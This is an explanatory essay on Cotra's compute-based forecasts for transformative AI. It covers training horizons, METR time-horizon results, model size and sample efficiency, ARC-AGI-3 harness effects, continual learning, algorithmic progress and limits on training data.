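Cotra listed several ways to give a model feedback sooner. The most familiar is to have people score an action before its results arrive and train a reward model on their ratings. This takes especially little compute if judging the work requires a much smaller network than doing it.

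Human scoring fails when people can't recognise good work early. An editor can tell at once whether a paragraph is clear, but an investor is much less able to tell whether a young company will survive. A model trained on the investor's ratings would learn to make investments that this investor likes. If the investor makes a consistent mistake, more computing power only helps the model learn it.

Imitation also avoids the wait, because an expert's behaviour already reflects the long-term lessons. A skilled negotiator may have spent twenty years learning from deals that took months to conclude, but a model that copies the negotiator gets a correction for every sentence. However, good records are scarce, and small errors add up. A model that departs slightly from what the expert would have done may end up in a situation the expert never faced, and the records won't show how to recover from it.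 The longer the task, the more chances there are for this to happen.

A developer can also build long decisions out of short steps of reasoning, as in Cotra's example of selling a company. DeepMind trained its Go program AlphaGo Zero in essentially this way. The network suggested promising moves, and a search procedure used the network to look many moves ahead and find a better move than its first guess. Training then adjusted the network to choose that better move immediately, which improved the next search, and the cycle repeated. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a more general version, called iterated distillation and amplification, in which a model learns to reproduce the conclusions of a long chain of its own reasoning.

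In Go, a program can use the rules to work out exactly what position each move leads to. Reasoning about a company or a disease, however, depends on premises that may be false, and more reasoning can't supply facts that nobody has collected. Errors also accumulate. If each step is right 99% of the time and one wrong step ruins the conclusion, a chain of 100 steps succeeds only about 37% of the time. Checking the steps helps only where they can be checked reliably.

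A model trained only on short tasks may sometimes be able to do long ones. Cotra expected a large enough model, trained on arithmetic problems with more and more digits, to learn the rules of arithmetic and then handle numbers far longer than any in its training. Humans are also some evidence for this kind of generalisation, since they can pursue goals that extend well beyond one generation, which is longer than the horizon over which evolution could select for such behaviour.

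But a long multiplication only repeats the same steps, while a long project can contain difficulties that short ones lack, such as remembering why a decision was made or noticing that the original plan no longer makes sense. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives the example of the AI model Claude playing a Pokémon game. Claude spent hours wandering through levels that a person could finish in minutes, often repeating itself or seeming to forget where it was. It could choose a reasonable next move, but making a series of such moves did not get it through the level.

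The long part of a task might also be simple. In another of Cotra's examples, an agent has to learn to control a complicated body, and it earns a reward only if it moves left for 10,000 steps. Learning to move is difficult but gives quick feedback. Learning to go left has a horizon of 10,000 steps, but there is almost nothing to learn. If the quick skill needs N pieces of feedback and the slow one needs M, the average horizon is

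(N × 1 + M × 10,000) / (N + M)

With N at a million and M at 10, the average is about 1.1 steps. With M at 1,000, it is about 11. Cotra thought something like this had happened with the game Dota 2. A match takes about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's system played very well with a horizon of about two minutes because its excellent fighting made up for its mediocre strategy.

This may not help with research, since choosing the right question can matter more than running the experiments quickly. A behaviour that is simple to describe may also be hard to discover. The agent in the example has to go left 10,000 times in a row before it receives any positive feedback. Cotra also doubted whether a network's capacity can be divided among separate skills, as the formula requires.

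The developer can also save computation when the model acts only at the beginning of a task. Suppose the model spends an hour designing an advertising campaign, and the results come in over a year. The developer has to pay to run the model for that hour and to track or simulate the campaign, but not to run the model for the whole year. That could reduce the computation by a factor of several thousand, though it doesn't shorten the wait for results. If the campaigns run in the real world, the model can learn from thousands of them at once, but it still gets only one round of results a year. The saving disappears if doing the job well requires adjusting the campaign every week.

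Finally, developers can choose work that naturally gives quick feedback. Cotra suggested the part of a venture capitalist's job spent studying a new company and deciding whether to invest, as well as parts of law, consulting, medicine and computer security. A model could do these parts while people handled the long-term relationships, but the work left to people would limit how much faster the whole job could be done. These jobs also may not give quick feedback even though each case is short, since it may take ten years to learn whether an investment decision made in a week was right.

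Developers can combine these methods. For example, they might pick a task that takes days, find that most skills learned over five minutes carry over to it, and use human feedback for part of the rest. Cotra thought doing this well would take a lot of infrastructure and experience, so she found it more plausible that developers could reduce horizons to a few minutes by 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. Her formula treats H as fixed by the task, but in practice H also depends on how well developers can design training for it.

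### Short training and long work

AI systems can now complete much longer tasks than they could when Cotra wrote. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems' abilities, measures this with a "time horizon". It gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do them. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing.

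METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave a 50% time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. In May 2026, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. It later said its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust either. The increase from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours is a factor of about 270, but these tests cannot reliably measure how far beyond 16 hours the best models can go.

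These time horizons describe what a finished model can do, measured in the time a person would need. They differ from H, the effective horizon length of a training problem, which is the amount of experience a model must process before it is clear whether a change helped. *Beyond The Last Horizon* makes the two a little easier to confuse. It introduces METR's results, uses Cotra's definition to explain why AI systems have trouble with long tasks, and mentions only in a footnote that her definition is somewhat different.

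A task's effective horizon length can be longer or shorter than the time the task takes. A hand of poker takes a minute or two, but luck affects each hand so much that a model might have to play thousands before anyone could tell whether a change had improved its play. A programming project could take a person two days but consist of steps that a computer can check within seconds, so a model might learn to do the whole project from quick feedback.

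METR's time horizon also depends on the test conditions. By its formal definition, people in METR's early results had a time horizon of only about an hour because many gave up on problems they could not solve, even though they could carry out projects that last for months. One forecaster at AI Futures Project was so unsure how the tests related to real work that his estimate of the time horizon an AI would need to match the best programmers ranged up to 1,200 years.

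Cotra's formula suggests how far apart the two quantities can be. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and, at the ratio of computation to parameters that Cotra assumed, does 3 × 10¹³ FLOP per subjective second. With her K and α, it needs about 7 × 10¹² pieces of feedback. If H were 16 hours, training would take about 10³¹ FLOP, or more than $100 trillion at her 2020 price. Even if computing had become a hundred times cheaper, the run would cost over a trillion dollars, more than any developer has spent. With H at one second, the same run would take about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and cost about $2 billion at the 2020 price. The model is hypothetical, and the constants may be far off for networks that have already learned a great deal from text. But the estimate for 16 hours is so far above what developers have spent that they almost certainly did not get models to complete 16-hour tasks by training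 them with an average horizon of 16 hours.

That counts against the strongest version of the long-horizon view, in which a model can do long tasks only after an enormous amount of practice on equally long ones. It doesn't establish which of the shortcuts produced the improvement. AI Futures Project guessed in 2025 that training consisted of perhaps 90% text prediction, 9% simple programming problems and short essays, and 1% everything else. If that was still true of later models, training on short tasks must transfer very well to long ones. But developers have also been adding longer tasks to training. METR suggested that horizons grew faster after 2024 because developers had begun to use RL, with rewards for successful outcomes, to train models to take many actions in a row. The improvement could therefore come from better transfer, more practice on long tasks, or tasks that a computer can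 score at many points.

AI Futures Project gives a reason to expect the transfer to improve as tasks get longer. People manage very long projects by dividing them into stages and working on one at a time. Mark Zuckerberg founded Facebook without having practised building twenty-year companies. He wrote a website, then raised money, then hired people, and changed his plans when something went wrong. If an AI system learned to organise work like that, going from year-long tasks to century-long ones might take fewer new skills than going from one-second tasks to day-long ones. In terms of Cotra's ten tiers, q would rise towards the long end, and practice on the longest tasks would become almost unnecessary. The argument is less convincing where the stages give slow or misleading feedback. A founder can see within weeks whether people use the website, but a scientist may finish every stage of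 a project competently and learn only at the end that the question was not worth asking.

Experiments that vary the length of practice attempts are better evidence than the abilities of finished models, because they show what the practice contributed. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Elastic Horizon*, trained language models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters to complete tasks by giving commands to other software. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed or ran out of steps. Raising a low step limit improved the success rate, but above a certain point the rate levelled off while the computation per attempt kept rising in proportion to its length. The researchers then adjusted the limit automatically during training, keeping it slightly above the number of steps within which 90% of recent successful attempts had finished. This gave the best success rates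 of the methods they compared and used up to 25% less text per training step on one of the two benchmarks.

The limit on steps is related to H but not identical to it. When the only reward comes at the end, a longer attempt takes more computation per reward and divides the credit among more actions. Earlier experiments that Zhang and colleagues cite suggest that the order of practice also matters. Xi and colleagues (2025) found that training with a high step limit from the start "quickly collapses" because the agent falls into repetitive reasoning and useless actions. Raising the limit gradually worked much better. Shen and colleagues (2025) found that agents with a fixed limit of 30 steps wasted many of them early in training and did worse than agents with a shorter limit.

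These results support the view that short practice prepares a model for longer practice, which is what Cotra's q is meant to capture. Like pretraining before RL, short practice seems to help because the agent then succeeds at the whole task often enough to learn from its scores. But the step limits in the comparison that Zhang and colleagues plotted went no higher than 50, far fewer steps than a research project would take. The levelling-off also means that raising the limit is no substitute for harder tasks, because an agent that already has enough steps to finish its tasks gains nothing from being allowed more.

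## Model architectures and how efficiently they learn

Besides the horizon, Cotra's formula for training compute includes three quantities that describe the network: how much arithmetic it does per second of experience, how many parameters it has, and how many examples it needs for each parameter. The formula leaves out how much past experience the network can use at once. An architecture that is efficient in one of these respects may be inefficient in another, so its overall efficiency depends on the task.

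### Where the costs arise in a transformer

A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer has two steps. The attention step compares the token with all the earlier ones and mixes in information from those that seem relevant. The feedforward step processes each token separately, multiplying its list by large tables of parameters.

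Most of the parameters are in the feedforward steps. As Cotra explains, a simple feedforward network does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter each time it runs, so doubling the parameters doubles the arithmetic. Attention compares each new token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. The computer also has to keep some numbers in memory for each earlier token. These requirements limit how much text a model can take into account at once, which is called its context window.

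A mixture-of-experts model reduces the computation in the feedforward layers. Its designers divide many of the parameters into blocks, called experts, and a small routing network selects a few of them for each token. A recent example is Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral. It has 128 experts and uses four of them at a time, plus one that is always active (news.at, *Mistral Large 4*). Only 52 billion of its 1.05 trillion parameters are active at each step (Mistral 2026), so it does about a twentieth of the arithmetic it would do if all of them were. It saves no memory, though, because any expert may be needed for the next token, and Mistral's own examples run the model on eight graphics processors.

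### Three hundred trillion parameters

Cotra estimated how many parameters a transformative model would need by starting from the brain's computation, for which her central guess was 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She multiplied this by ten because she thought human-designed architectures were somewhat less sophisticated than nature's. To convert computation into parameters, she noted that typical networks do between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they run. She expected a transformative model to run between 0.1 and 10 times per subjective second, based on how fast people read and react and how often synapses fire. These ranges allow anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters. She chose a value towards the low end, about 3 × 10¹⁴ (slightly fewer than the number of synapses in a human brain), because developers would try to keep the count down to save on data.

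Mistral Large 4 has nearly 300 times fewer parameters than this, or nearly 6,000 times fewer counting only active ones. The gap in computation is even larger. Ignoring attention, and assuming two FLOP per active parameter per token and four tokens per subjective second, the model uses about 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, less than a twenty-thousandth of Cotra's figure.

Mistral Large 4 shows that a network can do a lot of skilled work at a small fraction of the human brain's size. It has about as many parameters as a mouse has synapses, and Mistral promotes it for programming and for defending computer networks. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), Cotra wrote that her method gave her little idea what to expect from models of this size, and left her wondering how well a mouse could program if people had bred mice to write code for millennia. The comparison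 does not refute her estimate, which was for a model that would transform the economy, and nobody claims that Mistral Large 4 does that. Nor is it the strongest model. By Mistral's own account, open models from China score higher on a widely used index, and the companies with the leading closed models mostly keep their parameter counts secret.

Brain size could also be the wrong guide because animals and developers face different constraints. One commenter on the 2022 post argued that an animal can't easily get more data without living longer or taking in information faster, so evolution may have given it a bigger brain than it would need if data were easier to get. A developer can often buy more data and train a smaller network for longer. Another commenter replied that the bigger network still learns more from each new example, and that fast learning is most of what people mean by intelligence.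 The smaller network may be enough if the important task resembles its training, but the reply is much stronger if the task keeps presenting new problems.

Researchers have also revised their estimates of how training data should grow with network size. With Cotra's constants, a network of a trillion parameters needs about seven examples per parameter, and one of 300 trillion needs only about two. The 2022 "Chinchilla" study, named after the language model it introduced, found that data should instead grow in proportion to parameters. Going from one trillion to 300 trillion parameters would then take 300 times as much data, rather than the roughly 96 times that Cotra's formula gives. This makes a network of fixed, brain-like size more expensive to train. For a developer who cares only about reaching some level of ability, however, the study identifies a cheaper combination of size and data.

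Some problems require far fewer than a trillion parameters. *ARC-AGI* is a series of tests built around unfamiliar puzzles. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), networks with only 7 million parameters and no pretraining have reached competitive scores on it by repeatedly adjusting themselves to each puzzle. These networks can't do tasks such as writing an email, so they can't replace a large model. But on this kind of problem, a suitable way of learning made up for having about 150,000 times fewer parameters than Mistral's model.

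### Why a model might have to learn how to learn

Sample efficiency is how little practice a learner needs to reach a given skill, and Cotra thought that this was where existing methods were furthest from human ability. Professional players of Dota 2 train for a few years. OpenAI's system trained on 7,000 years of play. In 2020 she reasoned from such cases to the possibility of very expensive training:

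1. A transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does. If it replaced workers in general, it would have to pick up each job as it went. If it sped up science, it would have to master a changing field with little human help, because people couldn't keep up.
2. Gradient descent learns far less efficiently than people do. It applies the same simple update rule to every example, whereas a person can reason about what a particular mistake means. It had not improved dramatically in decades of use, so researchers probably could not design a replacement by hand that matched people.
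3. Developers would therefore need meta-learning. They would use gradient descent to find a network that has its own, better way of learning, and practise it on many unfamiliar skills.
4. Evolution selected good learners over whole generations, so it might take months or years of experience to tell which of two similar models learns better. The effective horizon would then be very long.

The numbers for games oversimplify the comparison with people, because they leave out the years a child has spent seeing, moving and listening before picking up a controller. In the discussion under the 2022 post, one commenter put a person's sensory input at about a million bits a second, or 10¹⁵ bits over some 30 years. That is more than a hundred times as much data as GPT-3's 300 billion tokens, which come to at most 6 × 10¹² bits if each token holds 20. The commenter answered that most sensory data is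 repetitive, and that Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from early childhood, became a writer without most of it. Both points are reasonable. People do learn from few examples, but probably in part because of what they have already learned, and pretraining may give a model a similar advantage.

The last step of the argument is the weakest. Cotra called generation length a "naive" default, and developers can often measure a learner's quality much sooner. To compare how well two models learn skills that take an hour, a developer needs many hour-long lessons rather than many lifetimes. Long lessons are necessary only if the skills take months to learn, or if learning over months depends on abilities that short lessons don't exercise.

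In 2022 Cotra gave up the first step for cases where the task is AI development. She had not seen much evidence that meta-learning had come to require less compute, but she now thought that coding models could speed up AI development while doing work similar to what they had practised, and that they could help develop efficient learners later. One of her reasons was that a program's code shows most of the thinking behind it, while a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and trial and error behind an experiment. This removes the need for human-like learning only to the extent that the research resembles work the models have practised. An engineer who speeds up a known training method can rely largely on past practice, but a researcher who has to make sense of an unexpected result may not be able to.

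Cotra also said she would change her mind about meta-learning if a model that had trained on various video games could then learn to play a new one decently within a few hours. She gave little weight to language models' ability to pick up a pattern from a few examples in their input, such as English sentences followed by French translations, because a bilingual person would see the pattern at once and have nothing to learn. EfficientZero, a system that worked out how a simple video game behaves from about two hours of play, didn't persuade her either, because she thought a person would grasp what was going on in 15 to 60 seconds.

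### Learning an unfamiliar game

In her 2020 report, Cotra had estimated the cost of training such a model. She set the effective horizon at an hour, or 3,600 subjective seconds, because people take hours to learn an unfamiliar game well. She assumed a network somewhere between a bee's brain and a mouse's, with at least 3 billion parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second. Her formula then gives

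3,600 × 10¹¹ × 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

which would have cost about $200 million at her 2020 price. Her text prints 10¹¹ in place of 3 × 10⁹ in the last bracket. That would give about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and $4 billion, but 3 × 10⁹ produces the result she states. She found it unsurprising that nobody had spent this much on a skill with so little commercial value.

The last two factors give the number of lessons, about 65 billion. At an hour each, that is more than 7 million years of play. Thousands of copies of a model can practise in parallel, but AI Futures Project points out that there aren't even a billion video games to practise on. Playing the same few games repeatedly would mostly teach a model those games. Cotra sets this problem aside in her estimate by assuming that data is not a bottleneck.

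By September 2026, models could do something close to what she had asked for. ARC-AGI-3, the newest test in the series, requires a model to explore unfamiliar games, work out their rules and goals without instructions, and plan its moves (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then scored 62.7% under the same conditions that ARC Prize offers every developer, and 99.9% with a different way of managing its memory, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. On 96% of the levels, it needed fewer actions than the median person who took the test. It wrote down the rules of each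 game in logical form and invented a shorthand to keep track of them.

This is strong evidence that a model can learn a new environment from little experience, at least when the environment is small and follows fixed rules. It doesn't show how much training the ability required. OpenAI could have trained Astra on billions of artificial games, or the ability could have come mostly from training on text and code. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra observes that good tests of meta-learning and transfer are hard to build because outsiders don't know what a model has trained on. A video game that takes many hours to master would be a harder test, because the player has to keep improving after learning the rules.

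### What the harness adds

Astra's two scores came from the same network with the same parameters, but with different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* defines a harness as the software around a model that controls its tools, its memory between requests and its context. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes both versions. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse previous work. Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter, and the run cost $19,000 instead of $26,000.

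OpenAI had already found that memory was holding back an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* attributes the problem to two features of the harness OpenAI had been using. One discarded the model's private reasoning after each step, so the model could see the board but not why it had made its earlier moves. The other cut off older parts of the conversation as it grew.

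Other developers report even larger gains with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which scored about 30% without a special harness. NVIDIA says its agent system brought the model to 100%, and Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports nearly the same result with software anyone can inspect. Both results are the developers' own claims. A harness built for a particular test may contain some of its designers' understanding of that test, which would make the model look like a better learner than it is. Still, the results are consistent with OpenAI's explanation that much of the difficulty was in retaining what the model had worked out.

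This means that a network's learning efficiency can't be judged apart from its harness. A transformer's parameters stay fixed while it plays, so everything it learns about a game has to be in its context or in notes it can consult. A harness that discards this information makes an efficient learner look inefficient. The network still matters, since Astra scored about twice as high as Opus 5 when neither used a custom memory system. But some of the shortfall in sample efficiency turned out to come from the harness software, and fixing that costs much less than training a larger network over longer episodes.

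### Learning on the job

A model can forget an ARC-AGI-3 game once it ends, but most jobs require a worker to keep improving for months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argued that language models' inability to do this was the main reason companies had not got more human-like labour out of them. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to get them to do short tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and rated their work 5 out of 10. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing many small things for themselves and thinking about what his audience liked.

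He compared instructing a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes. He argued that no set of notes would be good enough. Models improved within a session after he rewrote a few of their paragraphs, but they lost the improvement when the session ended. Summaries helped only a little. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code would often undo an improvement he had worked hard to find with it, because the summary had left out the reason for it. He thought that if AI progress stopped, models would replace less than a quarter of white-collar employment, and he gave even odds that by 2032 an AI could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person.

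Zvi, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, doubted the saxophone comparison because a model can read hundreds of thousands of tokens of notes, look up millions more, and build tools for itself. A teacher can also send in exactly the same student, in the same state of mind, as many times as necessary. Context windows have become more useful since then. The programmer Simon Willison reports that Astra scored 100% on an OpenAI test of finding information in texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3% at up to a million.

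A million tokens is still not much experience. It amounts to less than four days of nonstop reading, at a speed at which GPT-3's training text would take 3,000 years. Six months of experience in a job would not fit, so a model would have to rely on summaries or outside notes, where Patel saw the reasons for decisions get lost. Finding a stated fact in a long text is also easier than developing a sense of what an editor will like.

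The alternative is continual learning, in which the model's parameters keep changing after it starts work. An author of the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, replying to Patel, expected developers to start with a crude version, an extra round of training on recent work every week and later every day, and to find a more elegant method afterwards. He put even odds on continual learning by the end of 2028, mainly because he expected AI systems to be speeding up AI research by then. Because his forecast relies on that speedup, it is a weak answer to anyone who thinks AI needs continual learning before it can do such research.

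Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, gave a more direct reply. He thought people learn on the job much as a model learns in RL, by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Models do this worse because they are less reliable at judging their own work and learn less from each adjustment. Those are differences of degree, and both were shrinking. He also doubted that learning on the job was the main obstacle in most useful work. At the time, models fell behind human programmers within three hours, before a person would have learned much from the job.

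Greenblatt expected AI research to be fully automated before models could learn as well as the best human learners, because developers could make up for inefficient learning with more practice, and every copy of a model benefits from that practice. He estimated that a human lifetime involves about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, while training runs would soon reach 10²⁷, more than 3,000 times as much. He thought a model that learned as much per FLOP as a person does would quickly far exceed human ability. Patel agreed that continual learning would have enormous effects once it worked, since copies could pool what they learned in different jobs. The two disagreed mainly about whether continual learning had to come before fully automated AI research.

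Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, is more pessimistic about the whole architecture. In September 2026 he was still calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that machines need to learn how the world works from video and other sensory data, and to plan with that knowledge, instead of predicting text. Astra's written models of unfamiliar games are some evidence that a language model can work out how a new environment behaves. They are much weaker evidence about the physical world, where the rules are far messier and nobody can write most of them down. His objection therefore matters more for robots and laboratory science than for programming, and it would not rule out transformative AI if a task done entirely on computers were enough.

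### How fast algorithms improve

Even an inefficient architecture may become practical to train if researchers keep reducing the computation that training requires. Cotra's forecast assumed that training efficiency would grow by around 30% a year. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the actual growth at about 200% a year, or threefold. Other estimates for language models are about sixfold and between 16-fold and 60-fold a year. The differences between these rates compound over time. The table shows how long each rate would take to cut the computation for a training run by a factor of a thousand, the width of one of Cotra's horizon classes.

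| Improvement per year | Time to a thousandfold reduction |
|---|---|
| 1.3 times (Cotra's assumption) | 26 years |
| 3 times | 6.3 years |
| 6 times | 3.9 years |
| 16 times | 2.5 years |
| 60 times | 1.7 years |

The estimates differ largely because they measure different things. Some measure how much less computation a newer method needs to predict the same text equally well. Others measure how much less it needs to reach the same test scores, which also includes gains from better training data and RL. The highest estimates measure how little computation a developer needs to match a result that a leading model reached earlier. Developers who are catching up know that the result is possible and can train on the leading model's answers, so they may improve much faster than the leaders do. Some methods also save more computation in large networks than in small ones, so the estimates depend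 on the size of the models compared.

Cotra deliberately chose a low rate of progress. A study of image classifiers had found that the computation needed to match a 2012 network fell by a factor of 44 in seven years, halving about every 16 months. She thought such studies overstated progress towards a transformative model, because many researchers had worked directly on those narrow benchmarks, while nobody could measure progress on a model that didn't exist. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. Her reasoning still applies to tasks without a good test, but it applies less to programming, where researchers can measure improvement on work close to what they want done.

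All these rates measure how much computation training takes, not how many examples it needs. If a developer finds a way to process each token with half the arithmetic, training takes half the computation but just as many tokens. For a task with only a few hundred good examples, the developer can use the saved computation to train the model on them more times, but still has no new examples.

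## Training data and practice environments

A developer who runs short of examples can collect more recordings, pay skilled people to be recorded doing the work, or build an environment where the model can practise. A model learns something different from each, so plenty of one does not always make up for a shortage of another.

### What different kinds of data teach

Recorded text and images are by-products of things people did for their own reasons. A model trained to predict them learns language, facts and the kinds of argument people write down. A cookbook can teach it a lot about bread, but cookbooks seldom describe how a baker presses the dough and decides to wait another twenty minutes.

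A demonstration captures that decision if the record also shows what the dough was like. A pretrained model can learn from a fairly small number of demonstrations which of its many possible actions is the right one. But demonstrations leave out everything the expert didn't do. Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI in 2026 to build datasets, says that even when a person has taken a good path, it is hard to tell whether other paths would have ended well or badly (The Decoder, *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*).

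Experience covers those other paths, because the model can bake the loaf too early and get a low score for it. Experience can also provide demonstrations. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI, report that developers save a model's successful attempts and train on them as examples. This requires only one good attempt at a task, whereas RL needs several attempts at the same task with different outcomes.

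Data can be abundant overall and still scarce for a particular task. Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024) estimates that there are about 0.78 trillion tokens of public code and 20 trillion of private code. Together that is more than the 15 trillion tokens of all kinds that Meta used to train Llama 3, but less than 4% of the code is public. Even a developer who had all of it might find few examples of a particular job, such as working out why a payment system fails once a month, because code contains the finished repair but usually not the wrong guesses that led to it.

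### How much text a large model needs

Cotra assumed that the data a model needs grows as P^0.8, where P is its number of parameters. She relied heavily on Kaplan and colleagues' *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which put the exponent at about 0.74. The Chinchilla study by Hoffmann and colleagues raised that estimate to 1, which means data grows in proportion to parameters. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) puts the resulting rule at around 20 tokens per parameter.

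For the 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters of Cotra's central estimate, the rule gives

20 × 3 × 10¹⁴ = 6 × 10¹⁵ tokens

or 6,000 trillion. Her own constants give about 650 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues estimate the usable stock of public text at 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Their figure leaves out low-quality text and allows for a model reading the rest several times. The other stocks in the table come from the full paper, *Will we run out of data?* (2022), which they have since revised, and include material of any quality.

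| Stock or requirement | Trillions of tokens |
|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | 130 |
| Usable public text, adjusted for quality and rereading | 300 |
| Web pages that search engines index | 510 |
| The whole web | 3,100 |
| Images | 300 |
| Video, at 30 tokens per second | 1,350 |
| Needed for Cotra's network, by her constants | 650 |
| Needed for Cotra's network, at 20 tokens per parameter | 6,000 |

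At 20 tokens per parameter, Cotra's network would need 20 times the usable stock of training data. Even the whole web, together with all the images and video, would not be enough, at about 4,750 trillion tokens.

However, the rule describes the best use of computing power when data is plentiful, and a developer without enough data can depart from it. By the formula that *Fast and Simplex* (2025) takes from Hoffmann and colleagues, a model's error in predicting text is

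L = E + A / P^α + B / D^β

where D is the number of training tokens and A, B, α and β are constants. E is the part of language that no model could predict. If D is stuck at 300 trillion, a larger model still reduces the middle term, but the last term stays where it is. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that developers could gain the equivalent of about a hundredfold increase in training computation this way before progress levels off. Some of the feedback a large model needs could also come from practice, which does not depend on what people have published.

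So far, developers have mostly departed from the rule in the opposite direction, training small models on far more text than it recommends because small models are cheaper to run. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was trained on about 210 tokens per parameter. Villalobos and colleagues gave an 80% chance that developers would begin using the whole stock of text between 2026 and 2032, or possibly sooner if they trained small models very heavily.

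In 2022 the same group predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024, but they revised this after other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages could be better training data than books and papers, and that models could be trained on the same text more than once without much harm. Better methods may stretch the supply again, but people will not write new text fast enough to end the shortage. According to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025), web text grows by about 3% a year while the computation used for pretraining quadruples. Under the Chinchilla rule, four times the computation is best used to train a model twice as large on twice as much text, so demand for text would double every year.

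### Getting more from the same text

Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that, for their models and data, up to four passes through the same text were nearly as good as fresh text. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), they also found that further passes quickly became less useful. With too many passes a model overfits, meaning it gets better at reproducing its training text and worse at predicting other text.

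Kim and colleagues studied how far a developer with unlimited computing power could push this limit. They gave their models only 200 million tokens, about as much language as a person has taken in by the age of 20, according to Educating Silicon. To reduce overfitting, they used weight decay, which steadily pulls the parameters towards zero and makes memorising harder. Their largest models needed 30 times the usual amount. They also trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, which helps because each model tends to learn different patterns. They estimated that combining these methods with larger models could match the best result of the standard recipe with 5.17 times less data. The standard recipe already included rereading, so this saving comes on top of it. In a more practical test, they continued training an existing model on mathematical text, and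 their methods improved it more with 4 billion tokens than ordinary training did with 73 billion.

If the fivefold saving held for Cotra's network, the network would still need about 1,200 trillion tokens, four times the usable stock of 300 trillion. Assuming the saving holds at that scale is also a very long extrapolation, since the usable stock is 1.5 million times as much text as the models in the main experiments had.

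Another difficulty is time. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) varied the batch size, which is how much text a model processes before each adjustment of its parameters. Smaller batches make the adjustments noisier, which seems to hinder memorising. With the best batch size, a model of 1.5 billion parameters kept improving for 20 passes through its data instead of 8, and other changes to the training method raised this to 32. But small batches require many more adjustments, which have to happen one after another, so adding processors speeds up training only to a limited extent. Min extrapolates that a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text could take more than 20 years to get close to its best result. A developer with a deadline would have to use larger batches and accept a somewhat worse model.

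Models can also write new training text. Researchers at Meta trained more than 1,000 language models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). At the larger data budgets, models trained on a mix of one-third web pages reworded by a model and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same accuracy 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary web text alone. Training only on reworded text gave no such speedup. Mixtures that included textbook-style text written by a model showed signs of "model collapse", the decline that can occur when models learn from other models' output.

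Rewording apparently makes facts easier to learn, but it can't supply a measurement that nobody has taken. Synthetic data works better in mathematics and programming, where a model can write a thousand candidate programs and a computer can run them to see which ones work. Keeping only those programs adds information that the model did not have. This is probably why Villalobos and colleagues found reliable benefits from synthetic data only in narrow fields such as these.

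### Whether the text contains the skill

A trillion tokens are of little use if they don't teach the skill a developer wants. greghb, the commenter who thought the field had been lucky with GPT-3, gave the example of physics. Training text includes physics textbooks with the answers to the exercises at the back. A model that could do the exercises would predict those answers better, so training rewards learning physics to some extent. But nobody knew whether existing text contained enough evidence to learn physics from, and after reading GPT-3's output, greghb doubted that the model was learning any.

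He or she also doubted that anyone could tell whether a model had learned physics. A model can improve its predictions a great deal by learning grammar, which affects almost every sentence, so a good average score is weak evidence that it has learned physics. The evidence linking prediction scores to broader language ability came from two small comparisons, with 8 and 24 data points, and relied on people's impressions of whether a model sounded human.

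Kokotajlo replied that special data isn't necessary, because people become generally intelligent from ordinary experience, books and conversation. greghb answered that a person starts with an infant's brain, and that a transformer would learn far less from the same experience. Karnofsky agreed with greghb on this, but expected that developers could train a network extensively until it learned more like people do.

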